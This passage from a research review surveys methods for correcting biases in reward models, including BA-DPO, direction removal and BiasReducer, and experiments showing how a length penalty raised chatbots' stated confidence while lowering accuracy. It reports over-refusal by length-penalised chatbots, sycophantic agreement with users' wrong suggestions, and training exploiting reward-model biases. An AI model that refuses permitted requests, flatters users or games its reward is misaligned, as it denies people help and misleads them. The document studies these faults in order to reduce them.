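All these methods correct the reward without asking which raters had the bias. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, instead give each rater k a number θₖ for how much they favour a chosen feature, such as length. Let δ be 1 for an answer with the feature and 0 for one without it. The chance that the rater prefers A to B is then

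P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), where s = r(A) − r(B) + θₖ · (δ(A) − δ(B))

Suppose a short answer deserves a lead of 0.5, but a rater's liking for long answers adds 1 to the long answer. The rater then picks the long answer 62% of the time. Ordinary DPO would treat this as evidence that the long answer is better, whereas BA-DPO can attribute it to the rater's bias by setting the rater's θ to 1. BA-DPO estimates these numbers while it trains the chatbot. When a rater is known to like long answers, the chatbot learns less from a win for the long answer and more from a win for the short one.

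Ferrara and colleagues prove that the votes reveal only how raters' biases compare with one another. If every θ rises by 1 and the reward for long answers falls by 1, the predicted choices stay the same. So even if the votes show that one rater likes length more than another, we can't tell from them whether both like it too much.

The developer therefore has to decide how common the feature should be. BA-DPO's default target is how common it was in the starting model, which in effect treats the whole shared preference as bias. If longer answers really were better, this would remove an improvement the raters had good reason to want.

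The researchers tested BA-DPO on answers signed with names that suggested a gender and a race, using simulated raters who favoured some names. Ordinary DPO made a chatbot that had used each kind of name equally often sign with the favoured kind 96% of the time. BA-DPO removed 81 to 95% of that shift. On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 real raters, it removed about half of the length that DPO had added, with no loss in judged quality.

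The method can correct only features that the developer names. When the researchers named just one of the two planted biases, the method removed only part of that bias and left the other in place.

### Which biases yielded to removal

Removing a direction worked best for hedging. Before the correction, adding a hedge to the correct answer lowered the five reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. After it, the average drop was close to zero. The models still tended to score the plain version higher when they had ranked the answers correctly, and shifted towards the hedged version when they hadn't, so the correction did not simply make them score hedges higher in general.

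It also worked for length. The newer models chose the correct solution more often when it was padded, and about as often as before when it was concise. DeBERTa lost its preference for long solutions, but its choices were then close to random because it had never learned to judge the mathematics.

The correction partly removed position bias, a preference for answers in a certain place on a list. When the researchers moved the correct option through positions A to D in mathematics questions, DeBERTa's accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 27.7 points, which the correction reduced to 4.3. The newer models started with less bias and improved less, and the RewardBench 2 leader didn't improve at all on these questions.

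Removing a bias fully can also discard useful information. With the "low", "medium" and "high" labels, full removal raised the correlation between favoured confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the leading model. Removing half as much left the leading model's correlation unchanged. A developer therefore has to set α separately for each reward model.

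When the researchers corrected for several biases at once, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. They considered any loss under five points acceptable, which is generous because the best model on the leaderboard leads the fifth best by five points.

#### Sycophancy and familiar style

This treatment did not remove sycophancy. The researchers added a user's suggestion to each question and looked at the questions that the reward model answered correctly without it. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the five models preferred that answer between 24% and 63% of the time.

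Removing a direction for agreement often made models agree less with users' wrong suggestions, but it also made them agree less with users who were right. On one set of questions, a Skywork model's agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 36.5% to 16.0%. On questions the model had got wrong, its agreement with correct suggestions fell from 57.0% to 16.8%. For the AllenAI model on mathematics, the correction instead raised agreement with wrong suggestions from 75.6% to 88.7% and reduced agreement with helpful ones from 96.3% to 27.6%.

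A reward model needs to recognise when the user is right, but these models seem to represent that together with agreement for its own sake. Length is easier to separate from correctness because adding words to a correct sum doesn't make it wrong.

The researchers also found that reward models favour or penalise the writing styles of particular language models. They measured how typical each of 4,800 answers was of one language model compared with others. The correlation between this measure and the reward averaged only about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. They argue that a single direction can't remove this bias because style is hard to separate from content and varies from prompt to prompt. A developer could at least check whether a reward model favours the style of the chatbot it is meant to train.

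### A length penalty that cost accuracy

Even a successful correction to a reward model can go wrong during training. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2, a chatbot with 3 billion parameters, on scores from the top reward model on RewardBench 2, minus a length penalty. They took prompts from UltraFeedback and trained with GRPO, an algorithm that had the chatbot write four answers to each prompt and made the better-scoring ones more likely. For each penalty λ (0, 4 or 8 points per hundred tokens), they did four runs of 600 steps.

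They then tested the chatbot on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, where it had to give its own answer and say how likely that answer was to be right.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
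| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers that became wrong after the user objected | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The larger penalty lowered accuracy on TriviaQA by 15 points and raised stated confidence by 4. Training without the penalty had no such effect. A developer who checked only answer length and MMLU accuracy would have called the penalty a success, because answers were 17% shorter and MMLU accuracy was unchanged. At λ = 4, the changes in accuracy and confidence were too small to be statistically clear. Sycophancy did not change reliably at either setting.

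Lamparth and colleagues use the term *reward bias substitution* for what happens when a developer stops rewarding one feature and training pushes harder on another that the reward model still favours. They argue that a chatbot that has to be brief drops hedges first because they take up tokens and lower the reward model's score.

This explains why confidence rose better than it explains why accuracy fell. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, and 15 of those 19 points came from the chatbot being wrong more often. The researchers did not test whether the reward for confidence caused the change. The penalty may have been too strong and damaged the chatbot's ability to recall facts. The steady MMLU score doesn't rule this out, because that test supplies the possible answers and a model might still recognise a fact it can no longer recall.

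The experiment used one chatbot, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and its four runs at λ = 8 gave a wide 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy, from 29% to 52%. But Lamparth and colleagues cite similar evidence from Miao and colleagues (2025), who applied a length penalty to three other models. GPT-4 still rated the answers worse late in training, and the remaining fault was that the chatbots refused too many requests.

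Length is also linked to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies by eight chatbots to Reddit posts from people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for differences between chatbots and prompts. A penalty for length could therefore favour siding with the user, although this did not happen in their training experiment.

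### Why a fixed test can't detect substitution

Developers usually test a reward model on a fixed set of answers written by various chatbots. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this test can't show whether a correction removed a bias, moved it to another feature, or did harm by overcorrecting.

Suppose the reward is length plus confidence, and a correction removes the length term. Both features are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and β is 1. Training then raises each feature's average by its covariance with the reward.

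If length and confidence are unrelated in the starting model's answers, training raises confidence by 1 whether or not the developer removes the reward for length. If the starting model instead tends to sound more confident in shorter answers, with a correlation of −0.5, training on the original reward raises confidence by only 0.5, because that reward also favors longer answers, which are usually less confident. Training this model without the reward for length raises confidence by 1.

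The correction made the second chatbot more confident and left the first one's confidence unchanged. But the reward model and the test answers are the same in both cases, so every test score is the same too. Knowing the true quality of every test answer would not reveal the difference, because it lies in what the starting model writes. The full proof uses four starting models. The same correction cleanly improves one, improves another while adding a new bias, makes a third worse by moving the bias, and makes the fourth worse without moving it.

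The proof shows what can happen, but not how often. It also assumes that the test answers come from a source other than the starting model, as they do in standard benchmarks. Those benchmarks are still useful to developers. Xueru Wen and colleagues (2025), who are not the group that studied misleading answers, tested ten reward models. Accuracy on a fixed test had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results under best-of-N and 0.61 with results under reinforcement learning.

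#### Two corrections tested again

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two published corrections in practice. They had a small Llama model write 64 answers to each prompt, then used each of five reward models to pick the best answer, before and after correction.

The curve-fitting method of Huang and colleagues reduced the correlation between reward and length across prompts, but not among answers to the same prompt, which are the only answers best-of-N compares. By the usual measure, which takes all AlpacaEval prompts together, the average correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Within each prompt, the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and on mathematics problems it rose from 0.08 to 0.10.

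Subtracting the overall trend between length and reward can penalise longer answers for no reason, because some prompts call for longer answers. Suppose a reward model scores essays higher than one-line facts, but length doesn't affect its scores among essays. The correction would still lower a longer essay's score relative to a shorter one's. After this correction, the answers that two of the five reward models selected did slightly worse on AlpacaEval, even with that test's adjustment for length, and those that two others selected did slightly better. With the AllenAI model, accuracy on mathematics fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

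Removing a direction worked better: it weakened the correlation within prompts for all five reward models on AlpacaEval and improved the selected answers for four. With the fifth, the AllenAI model, the new answers won only 46% of comparisons with the old ones. Some of the researchers who ran this comparison also developed the method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

#### Thirty published methods

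Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on correcting preference-based training. None reported enough evidence to show that a correction had removed one bias without increasing another. In five, the correction made answers worse in at least one setting, though for two of these only the new tests showed it. Another 12 showed that the chatbot's answers had improved, but didn't report enough about its other biases. The remaining 13 didn't measure whether the answers had improved.

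Many of these methods may work well. The researchers set a demanding standard, and most of the work they reviewed predates it. Still, none of the 30 measured whether correcting the reward made a chatbot more confident, although a length penalty is especially likely to discourage hedging.

### What an adequate test would measure

Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward in best-of-N sampling or a short training run and examining the resulting answers. Developers should do the same with the original reward, so that any difference comes from the correction. They should measure whether the answers are correct, along with whichever of length, confidence and sycophancy the correction targets. Whoever judges the answers should not share the reward model's standards, or the test may repeat the model's mistakes.

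The test should cover at least two starting models from different families, because the same correction can help one and harm another. It should also report the spread of scores before and after correction. A correction that halves every score leaves the ranking and benchmark accuracy unchanged, but it also halves the weight of the reward relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then changes the chatbot less, and its answers may differ for that reason alone.

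If the answers get worse, developers can try weaker versions of the correction. An improvement at half strength would suggest that the original correction was too strong. If no strength helps, the feature probably carried useful information about quality. Even a thorough test covers only the features somebody thought to measure, so other biases may have grown undetected.

BiasReducer meets more of this standard than most earlier methods. It learns directions for seven features, including length, formatting, confidence, hedging and sycophancy, partly from answers rewritten to have more or less of each. For each feature, it picks a strength that keeps the loss of accuracy on held-out preference data within a set limit. On a new dataset, it selects the features that affect the scores most, without needing labels showing which answers people preferred.

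The version that combines several corrections raised reward models' average accuracy on three tests of biased judgement by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points. The 18-point gain was on the Arena pairs where style conflicts with the preferred answer, but it brought accuracy to only 51%, about the same as random guessing.

Liu and colleagues also trained two chatbots, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2, with one reward model before and after correction. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the answers. Each cell gives the result before training, after training on the original reward and after training on the corrected one:

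| | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.2, 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Average words | 274, 331, 285 | 301, 318, 291 |
| Quality (1 to 10) | 4.24, 4.29, 4.53 | 3.85, 4.02, 4.01 |
| Unnecessary verbosity | 0.53, 0.74, 0.58 | 0.66, 0.70, 0.55 |
| Sycophancy | 0.06, 0.08, 0.04 | 0.06, 0.11, 0.03 |

The corrected reward reduced verbosity and sycophancy compared with the original, and quality stayed the same or rose. This is the right kind of evidence because it comes from trained chatbots from two model families and covers more than one bias. However, the differences in sycophancy are small, and the main results don't include a margin of error for them.

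They also don't show whether the chatbots agreed less with users who were right, as happened when the Stanford experiments removed sycophancy. They include neither stated confidence nor accuracy on factual questions, so readers can't tell whether the shorter answers contained more false statements, as they did when Lamparth and colleagues penalised length.
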